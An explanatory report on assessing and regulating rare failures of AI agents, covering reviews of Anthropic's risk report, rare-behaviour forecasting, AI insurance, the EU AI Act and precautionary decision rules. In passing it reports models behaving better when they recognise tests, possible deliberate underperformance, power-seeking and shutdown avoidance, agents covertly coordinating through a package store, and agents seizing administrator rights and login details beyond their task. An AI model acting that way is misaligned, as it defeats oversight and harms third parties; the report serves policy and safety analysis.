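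METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

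They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report itself also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, that they may have stronger hidden capabilities, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The first limitation could weaken several arguments at once. If earlier models also behaved better when they recognised a test, then experience with them and direct assessment of current models could be wrong in the same direction, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it seems.

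Jurkovic and colleagues based their light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Their judgement is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's argument, not an independent measurement of the risk.

Limited capability is a sensible reason for reassurance because it doesn't require anyone to count rare events. If an agent can't carry out a long attack even when testers push it to try, its motives hardly matter. A model might underperform on purpose to hide its abilities, but the larger weakness is that this reassurance stops holding as models improve. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that it may not last long. It covered the danger that AI systems speed up AI research itself, and METR had extensive non-public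 data for it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less sure of its own "low" rating for this risk than before, because models had reached the ceiling of its best tests based on research tasks.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

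The rule of three discards useful information from a test, because it counts a run that nearly went wrong the same as one that was never in danger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of that information by estimating, for each prompt in a test, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Some prompts turn out to be much riskier than others, even if every actual answer was harmless.

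The forecast relies on a regularity in the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability of harm for the riskiest prompt one should expect among n. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to follow a power law, which means that it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase multiplies them by two-thirds. The next values are 6.1 and 4.1, which correspond to a chance of about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer can act on that forecast before any user has seen a harmful answer. (The real method fits the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.)

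These forecasts did well when Jones and colleagues checked them against larger samples. The researchers tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts of the highest risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely reassure developers.

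Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 on the questions that mattered most, where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that the answers might not match more open-ended behaviour. The British incident supports that warning, since the model's answers about attacks often did not match its actions.

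The method's main drawback is that it needs many samples to estimate small probabilities. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original model, then the original model's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester running the original model would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

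These are real advances, and they show that "we saw no failures" need not be the end of the analysis. They are still some way from predicting what agents will do:

- Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend further, but have not checked it at the scale of billions of queries.
- They assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mix, so the forecast allows for more use but not for new kinds of use.
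- Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason at length first. Extending the method to conversations requires a simulation of the user, and an agent would also need a simulation of the systems it acts on.

Both methods also require testers to define the behaviour in advance, because a person or program has to judge which outputs count. Nobody could have forecast how often agents would use a package store as a message board before someone had thought of the possibility. Broader categories are easier to define. A tester who didn't know how agents would get into systems outside their task could still have tried to estimate how often they would do so. Forecasting can therefore cover some emergent behaviour, if someone has named the type of harm and the test environment allows it to occur.

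### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers had a similar problem with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, since past losses were a poor guide to future ones. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the United States adapt its approach to terrorism insurance for use with AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The details include the coordinates of the crash and how soon cloud service returns. Participation is at least 90%, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

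An AI version would estimate severity, and could do so even for disasters with an unforeseen cause. The cost of a week-long outage at a major cloud provider depends mostly on who relies on the provider, regardless of whether the outage was caused by a terrorist, a storm or a group of agents looking for clues about a scorer. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers already have the skills for this, and that writing the scenarios would prompt people to think of countermeasures. They concede that AI catastrophes might be global or set off further catastrophes, which would require greatly expanding an exercise built around one place and one event.

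Insurers' estimates of the damage from a scenario don't show how likely it is. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the losses were more than $240 billion. If such an attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is more than $240 million a year, but if the chance is one in 100,000, it is more than $2.4 million. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, but a careful loss estimate can also make an implausible scenario seem more plausible than it is.

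To set a premium, insurers need to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack this data. Such a database would help most with frequent, moderate losses. For the rarest losses, insurers would face the same problem as testers, because the annual risk of a catastrophe could be worrying even after many years without one. After 20 such years, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on the annual probability.

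GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that dependence between agents is also a problem for insurers, because many losses can occur at once when a few companies supply the models behind most agents. An insurer can normally rely on most customers not claiming in the same year, but a flaw in one widely used model could lead thousands to claim in the same week. GovAI still thinks insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Losses beyond those limits may need government support like that for terrorism insurance in the US, where the government pays most of the losses above a set threshold and can later recover much of the money through surcharges on premiums.

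## How does a precautionary approach differ from a risk-based one?

A risk-based approach sets duties in proportion to how likely and how severe harms are, so it needs some estimate of likelihood. Tests and insurance records do not provide good estimates for the rarest failures of AI agents. A precautionary approach allows action before anyone has a good estimate. European law treats precaution as a part of risk management, and most actual rules for AI draw on both approaches.

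### The steps of a risk-based process

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, uses nearly the same definition. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Map" means setting out how people will use a system and what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. "Govern" applies across the other three and includes deciding who is responsible and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

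Suppose a company wants an agent to run its IT helpdesk. Staff send 20,000 requests a year, mostly about passwords and software, but 1,000 of them ask for access to files or systems, which the agent can grant by itself. With invented figures, a risk-based process might go like this:

1. Identify the hazards. The agent might install the wrong program, or give someone access to files they should not see.
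2. Estimate likelihood and severity. The agent makes a wrong installation once in 200 requests, and each costs £20 to put right, or £2,000 a year in total. A wrong grant of access could cause a data breach costing £200,000. The vendor guesses that this happens once in a million access requests, which gives an expected cost of £200 a year.
3. Assign a tier. Both figures are small for this company, so the agent goes into a low tier with light checks.
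4. Mitigate. The agent will now ask staff to confirm each installation. A person could also approve every grant of access, but at three minutes each that would take 50 hours a year and cost £1,500. Since it would save at most £200, the company decides against it.
5. Accept what remains. A manager signs off the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation, and reopens the matter if the estimates change.

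The weak point is the vendor's guess. If the vendor has tested 3,000 access requests without a failure, then by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That would mean one wrong grant a year, at an expected cost of £200,000. Human approval pays for itself if the true rate is above about one in 133,000, and the tests can't show whether it is. NIST's framework warns that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

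### The AI Act's tiers and dates

Legislators assigned most of the AI Act's tiers in advance, according to what a system is for. The table combines the four levels from the European Commission's *AI Act* with the dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
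| High risk | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other systems | No new duties | – |

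An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk deadlines, which were originally August 2026 and August 2027. According to the law firm Garrigues, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, among the changes.

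The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments merely bought time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. From a precautionary point of view, the delay looks worrying instead because companies could keep selling these systems while the duties were on hold.

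Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider (the company that develops a system or puts its name on it) must follow steps much like those in the helpdesk example. Article 9 of the Act requires it to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, estimate them, adopt measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Emergent behaviour mostly falls outside that wording because nobody has foreseen it. To catch such behaviour later, the Act requires providers to add what they learn from monitoring after release to their risk assessment. This works for faults that first appear on a small scale, but helps little if the first occurrence is disastrous.

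### Where agents fit

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026), written for a European confederation of data protection organisations, concludes that the Act covers agents because they meet each part of its definition of an AI system. An agent's risk tier then depends on its intended purpose. An agent that sorts CVs is high-risk, but the helpdesk agent probably isn't, even though it can give the wrong person access to the company's files. Its vendor may therefore only have to make sure that staff know they are dealing with an AI.

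Many agents have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system marketed for almost any task as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable and the provider does not consistently exclude them. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The draft is non-binding, but many general office agents would count as high-risk under it. It is a little odd that an agent could be classified as high-risk because it can sort CVs, while its power to grant administrator rights makes no difference to the classification.

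Article 14 also requires effective human oversight of high-risk agents, which Browne and colleagues consider especially hard to provide. A reviewer may not know what normal behaviour looks like in an agent that changes its methods or starts using a new tool mid-task. An agent may also act too fast for one person to check. At 30 decisions a minute and ten seconds per check, keeping up would take five people working without pause. In practice a company has to choose which decisions a person sees, and to choose well it needs some idea of which ones are dangerous.

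### Five points of difference

Precaution can sit inside a system of tiers, so it helps to compare the two approaches in their pure forms first.

| | Risk-based approach | Precautionary approach |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for action | An estimate of likelihood and severity that passes a threshold | Credible evidence of a serious threat, with or without a probability |
| Burden of proof | Usually on those who want a restriction | On the developer in the strong form, not assigned in the weak form |
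| Evidence that counts | Mainly measured rates, loss records and validated tests | Also precedents, plausible mechanisms and warning signs |
| Default | The activity goes ahead, with duties to match its tier | The activity waits in the strong form, or goes ahead with safeguards in the weak form |
| End of a measure | A lower estimate, or mitigation that leaves an acceptable risk | New evidence that removes enough of the doubt |

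The burden of proof matters most when evidence is limited. After 3,000 tests of the helpdesk agent without a failure, a regulator can't show that the failure rate is above one in 133,000, and the vendor can't show that it is below, so whichever side has to prove its case loses. Assigning the burden therefore often decides the outcome, even though it looks procedural.

The rows on triggers and evidence reflect a choice between two kinds of mistake. Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, compares precaution with "ordinary risk management" for competition authorities, but the comparison applies more widely. Precaution accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real threats. In an invented example, five of 100 agents are dangerous. A regulator that demands strong evidence restricts two of the dangerous agents and one harmless one. A regulator that acts on weaker signs restricts four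 of the dangerous agents and 19 harmless ones. The second regulator catches two more dangerous agents but needlessly restricts 18 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if missing a dangerous agent does more than nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. That may well be false for an agent that books holidays, but it is easy to believe for one that can attack other companies' servers.

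Lianos also describes simple defaults that regulators can apply when information is missing, such as presuming a danger once certain signs appear. Regulators then apply precautionary remedies in steps, so that they learn about the threat along the way. This makes it important to plan how a measure will end. A precautionary duty may last forever if nobody has to look for the missing evidence, whereas a risk-based duty can lapse when somebody revises an estimate.

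In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that AI law in general should be designed to be revised. They think the evidence dilemma is less stark than it looks, because legislators can change a rule once they know more, but they admit that this is difficult in practice because hard-won political agreements tend to stay as they are. They also recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. Supporters of precaution can also focus on the wrong danger.

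### The helpdesk agent under a precautionary rule

A precautionary rule for the helpdesk agent would be based on its power to grant access rather than on the vendor's guess. Misuse of that power could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, since nobody can recall leaked data. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a shared package store during a cybersecurity evaluation. This is weak evidence of how likely misuse is at a helpdesk, but it shows that agents can misuse access in ways their developers did not intend.

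The rule could let the agent handle passwords and software as before, but require a person to approve each grant of access. This is the £1,500 measure that the risk-based process rejected. The company would pay for it because it does not know whether the expected loss is £200 or £200,000.

The rule also needs a condition for ending it. A natural one is that the vendor shows the failure rate is below one in 133,000, because below that rate approval costs more than it saves. Showing this takes about 400,000 requests in which the agent proposes the right grant every time. The company would need 400 years to collect them, but a vendor with 1,000 such customers sees a million access requests a year and could collect the evidence in less than five months if the customers pooled their records. How long a precautionary measure lasts can therefore depend more on how people share evidence than on the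 danger. The usual cautions about clean records still apply, especially that the agent might behave differently once it knows nobody is checking.

The two processes give different answers here only because the risk manager treated the vendor's guess as a measurement. A more careful manager, using the whole range of possible rates, might well have chosen human approval too. The disagreement is sharper when the safeguard is expensive. If approval cost £150,000 a year, it would pay for itself only if the true rate were near the top of the range, and someone would have to decide how much to spend on the chance that it is.

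### How European law limits precaution

The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only for environmental policy, but the courts and the Commission have also applied it to health and food safety. In February 2000 the Commission published a Communication explaining how it would use the principle. The process starts with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If the evaluation identifies a potential danger but leaves too much uncertainty to determine the risk, politicians decide whether to act, given the level of protection they have chosen for the public.

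Any measure the authorities take must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, which usually rules out aiming for zero risk. It must also treat comparable situations alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas. The authorities must examine the advantages and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, although public health can outweigh economic costs, and they must review the measure as new scientific data arrive. The Communication also rejects a general reversal of the burden of proof. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so their makers must supply the evidence, but for other products the authorities decide case by case who must supply it.

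These conditions would favour requiring human approval of access grants over banning helpdesk agents. To be consistent, a regulator that lets an ordinary automated script change access rights without approval would have to explain why an agent is different. A good answer would be that the script does only what a programmer wrote, while an agent chooses its own steps.

The EU's Court of First Instance gave the leading judgment in September 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. Pfizer was the only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had banned it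 first. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the drug's authorisation anyway in 1998, and Pfizer sued.

The court ruled against Pfizer. It held that public authorities need not wait until it is fully apparent that a risk is real and serious, and that the Council could depart from its scientific advisers if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. But the court also ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical" risk, or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The available data must adequately support the claim that a risk exists, even if they do not prove it.

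This test is an awkward fit for emergent behaviour. Before May 2026, a rule against agents secretly organising through a store of software packages would have looked like conjecture. By August, after OpenAI and METR had published their reports, the same rule would have passed easily. A regulator that defines each danger narrowly can therefore act only after an incident has occurred. A broader definition would let it act sooner, because evidence that agents exploit loopholes and step outside their tasks can already support limits on their access. The judgment binds public authorities, but a company remains free to be more cautious with its own agents.

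### Precaution inside risk-based rules

The EU's rules for the most powerful AI models already mix the two approaches. According to European Parliament Research, the AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks, but general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, by their capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This trigger is precautionary because nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster before the extra duties apply. However, it leads to duties to assess and reduce risk, not a ban.

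The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with these duties. In the preamble to the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that they cannot yet fully assess with the available data. The only practical consequence stated there is that signatories should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading when they identify risks.

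The commitments themselves go further. They require signatories to define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, add a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signatories must always consider loss of control as one of those risks. Like the strong form of the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also sets the standard and judges whether the model meets it.

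Other parts of the Code are ordinary risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the commitment to name who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance about it. It also covers the duty to promote a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". The Code is voluntary, and European Parliament Research points out that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official standard would.

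NIST's framework also has a precautionary element. It advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risks sufficiently. For catastrophic risks, this advice does not depend on a measured probability.

In November 2026 two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement that would extend the mixture of the two approaches to agents. Issuing it jointly was unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" but still recommends a proportionate, risk-based approach. Lower-risk uses could move faster, while "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse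 deployments" would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

The word "or" is important in that recommendation. An inspector can check a deployment's autonomy and reversibility without knowing how often the agent fails. The helpdesk agent would probably qualify on both counts, although its intended purpose puts it in a low tier under the Act. The statement is advice and doesn't change the law, but it identifies the features of agents that the current tiers largely miss.

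### Do AI rules already come from precaution?

If existing rules contain this much precaution, the two approaches may not be real alternatives. Bronwyn Howell makes a version of this argument in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. In her account, the precautionary principle entered EU law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and led to the risk management found in product safety law and now in the AI Act. She argues that these frameworks suited older AI systems, which analyse large datasets, but fit generative models such as ChatGPT poorly. She would replace broad rules with case-based regulation of specific applications.

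The history is partly right. Providers of high-risk AI systems must show compliance before selling them, much as drug companies must, and this requirement partly reflects precaution. But the EU AI Act places no new duties on most AI systems, which is not a precautionary default. Providers also decide whether their own system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities, and for most of the listed uses they check compliance themselves. Howell's description of a "rigorous testing and approval process" fits medicines better than AI systems. Her account also relies on a proposed directive on AI liability, which the Commission dropped in 2025.

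The complaint about poor fit is stronger. Tiers based on intended purpose work badly for a model that can do almost anything, and worse for an agent that chooses its own methods. But her remedy has the same problem, because rules for specific applications also depend on what a system is for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been deployed to take a cybersecurity test, so no rule for hiring software or medical devices would have applied to them. The capability trigger for general-purpose models and the advisers' emphasis on autonomy and reversibility address this problem more directly, because neither requires anyone to know in advance what the agent will be doing when it goes wrong.

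### The case for resilience

Both approaches concentrate on the system that might cause harm. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in December 2026, Régis and colleagues recommend paying more attention to what that system might damage. They draw on a guide for policymakers written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide proposes limiting how far harm spreads, reducing vulnerabilities and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. For example, governments that know AI can help with some cyberattacks can strengthen hospitals' computer systems even if they don't know how many more attacks to expect.

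Resilience reduces the loss from a harmful event, and halving that loss halves the expected loss, whatever the event's probability. Resilience also helps when the cause is one nobody thought of. For example, a backup restores a deleted database no matter who deleted it.

But the probability p matters again once a measure has a cost C, because halving the loss L is worthwhile only if pL/2 is greater than C. The argument is strongest for measures that already pay for themselves against familiar dangers. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing £400,000 worth of data through ordinary faults, and backups costing £10,000 a year would prevent nearly all of that loss. The backups save about £20,000 a year on average from ordinary faults alone, so the protection against agents is free. A measure that protects only against a new and unmeasured danger can't be justified this way, and the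 case for it still depends on the argument about precaution.

Resilience can also shift costs from the developer to everyone else. Hugging Face had to shut out OpenAI's agents and replace stolen login details, and it would also have had to pay for better defences beforehand. Some harms also cannot be undone. A company can rebuild a server in a day, but it cannot make leaked medical records private again, so it has to stop the agent from reaching them.

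## Is there a consistent decision rule behind precaution?

A hospital that denies an AI agent access to patient records gives up something useful to avoid a harm of unknown probability. To justify that choice, the hospital needs a rule for deciding when such a loss is worth accepting, and the rule should also give sensible results for other agents and harms. Some critics of the precautionary principle think no such rule exists, because they think precaution either contradicts itself or violates basic conditions on rational choice.

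### When every option carries a risk

Suppose the hospital could use an agent to find and repair security flaws in its computer systems. The agent might break a system that patients depend on. Without the agent, the flaws would stay open longer, and criminals might use one to shut the hospital down. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm forbids both using the agent and not using it.

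The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to the strong form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), calling it "literally paralyzing". In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he adds that the strong form seems to give guidance only when people focus on a few risks and overlook the rest. He does not object to weak versions such as the one in the Rio Declaration.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that this objection works only if any risk triggers the principle and acting is about as risky as not acting. Most versions require a serious threat, and case studies of past hazards suggest that the risks are usually unequal. The first point is sound. The second is weaker because the case studies cover early warnings that regulators ignored, so they can't show how often warnings are wrong. Neither point helps the hospital, which faces a serious threat either way.

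The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better answer, which is that precautions must be proportionate. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) explains that this involves consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a precaution must not be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent, and efficiency means keeping its side effects to a minimum.

One way to apply this is to test the remedy by the same rule as the threat. Suppose the hospital's rule covers any harm that could close a ward and has a documented precedent. Agents have misused administrator rights before, so the rule counts against an agent that can change live systems. Criminals have shut hospitals through unrepaired software flaws, so it also counts against banning the agent. But the agent could write repairs for staff to test and install. If that plan leaves no threat that meets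 the rule's standard, the hospital can adopt it. If several plans pass, the most efficient is the one with the fewest side effects. If none passes, the hospital has to change its standard of harm or evidence before the rule can help. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule that any risk can trigger, but a rule with thresholds will often leave an option open.

### Precaution and trade-offs

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), where he proves two theorems to show that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes.

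The first theorem concerns a rule that prefers whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe and treats options as tied when catastrophe is equally likely. Suppose two plans for running a power grid each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic blackout, but the blackout would probably last a day under one plan and a month under the other. The rule rates the plans equal, although shifting probability from a worse outcome to a less bad one is plainly better. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the rule conflicts with this principle without any further assumptions. The problem is limited, though, because a supporter of precaution can break the tie by comparing how bad the blackouts would be.

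The second theorem is harder to escape. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four premises:

- **Precaution:** reject the option that is more likely to cause a catastrophe, provided the catastrophes are equally bad, neither chance is negligible and the difference is large enough.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if the ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
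- **Dominance:** never prefer an option to one that does at least as well whatever happens.
- **Ordering:** rank all the options, without going round in circles.

An invented choice between two agents shows where the conflict lies.

| | Catastrophe | Large saving | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Fast agent | 2% | 90% | 8% |

If the difference between 1% and 2% is large enough to matter, the precautionary premise rules out the fast agent, however much money it would save. This contradicts the Archimedean condition, which implies that people can trade savings against catastrophe.

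Boyer-Kassem has three replies to Peterson. First, Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can complete that list. Second, the Archimedean condition assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for catastrophe, which supporters of precaution deny. Third, Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. With invented numbers, one plan could kill the team in one way, with a probability of 10%, and the other in eight different ways, each with a probability of 3%. Peterson's rule compares 10% with 3% and picks the second plan, even though its total risk is 24%.

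Stewart revises the theorem to answer most of these objections. The new version covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome each, so the repair team is no longer a counterexample. It also doesn't require anyone to rank all options or compare all likelihoods. Its replacement for the Archimedean condition requires only that at least one trade like the fast agent be acceptable, and even this weaker condition contradicts the precautionary premise. Stewart answers the objection about unknown outcomes by arguing that precaution needs at least a rough description of the possible outcomes before it can guide a choice.

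In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds it difficult to reconcile precaution with any trade between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Yet most people make such trades. For example, they drive for convenience, although the lifetime chance of a fatal crash is not negligible. Anyone who thinks this is reasonable can't treat precaution as an absolute ban on extra catastrophic risk, but can still give catastrophes special weight in some circumstances.

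### When to look only at the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say what those circumstances are. His starting point was maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid, because it would reject a huge benefit to avoid a slightly worse outcome that almost never happens. Gardiner therefore adapted four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

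1. Nobody can estimate the likelihoods, or any estimates are very insecure.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

These conditions partly answer both critics. Ordinary risks don't trigger the rule, so it rarely forbids everything. And if people care little about extra gains, they lose little by refusing to trade safety for them.

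The second condition is the difficult one for AI, since many people care a great deal about what agents could do for medicine or for their own income. Lawfare has published an argument for applying maximin to AI where there is a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can yet quantify the costs and benefits. That may be reasonable for the worst dangers, but it requires arguing both that the dangers are real and that the benefits matter less. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about it. Even if that is right, Gardiner's rule may still be useful for the cases that meet its conditions.

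### One release under three rules

A developer has a new agent that may contain a serious fault. The developer can release it to everyone, release it in stages or hold it back. Full release gains 100 units of value if all goes well and loses 9,900 if the fault appears. Staged release gains 60 or loses 60, because the developer notices the fault while few people are using the agent. (All these figures are invented.)

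| Option | No serious fault | Serious fault | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −9,900 | −9,900 | 9,900 |
| Staged release | +60 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin compares the worst outcomes, in the fourth column, and favours holding back because 0 is the best of the three. But Gardiner's conditions do not support that result, because maximin rejects staging as well as full release, and a loss of 60 is hardly unacceptable.

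A rule called minimax regret uses the last column. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same situation. If there is no fault, holding back yields 0 when full release would have yielded 100, so the regret is 100. If there is a fault, staging yields −60 when holding back would have yielded 0, so the regret is 60. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is staging. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists prefer this rule to maximin as a version of precaution because it counts lost benefits.

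A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option it would never recommend can change its recommendation among the others. Suppose the developer could also keep the agent in the laboratory and pay for a study that nets −200 if there is no fault and +50 if there is one, because finding the fault would be informative. The study's largest regret is 300, so the rule would never recommend it. But the study raises the best result in the case of a fault from 0 to 50, which increases staging's largest regret to 110. The largest regret of holding back is still 100, so the recommendation switches from staging to holding back.

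Expected value avoids this problem but requires the fault's probability, p:

- Full release: 100(1 − p) − 9,900p = 100 − 10,000p
- Staged release: 60(1 − p) − 60p = 60 − 120p
- Holding back: 0

Full release beats staging if 100 − 10,000p is greater than 60 − 120p. That means 9,880p must be less than 40, so p must be below about 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 50% staging is best, and above 50% the developer should hold back.

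### When the probability is only a range

Tests seldom supply a single trustworthy figure for p. Suppose the developer knows only that it lies between 0.01% and 1%.

| Option | Expected value at 0.01% | Expected value at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 99 | 0 |
| Staged release | 59.99 | 58.8 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

Expected value alone can't determine the choice, because full release is best at one end of the probability range and staging is best at the other. Stewart discusses a two-step rule for such cases, drawn from the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The first step keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. This eliminates holding back, since staging has a higher expected value throughout. The second, cautious step picks the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value is 0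 for full release and 58.8 for staging, so the developer should stage the release.

With this rule, the amount of caution depends on which probabilities the developer can rule out. If evidence lowered the top of the range below 0.4%, the rule would recommend full release. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, the rule would recommend holding back, as maximin does.

Another approach is to treat the unknown possibilities as equally likely, which sets p at 50%. Full release then has an expected value of −4,900, while staging and holding back both have an expected value of 0. But nothing in the evidence supports 50%, which is 50 times the top of the developer's range.

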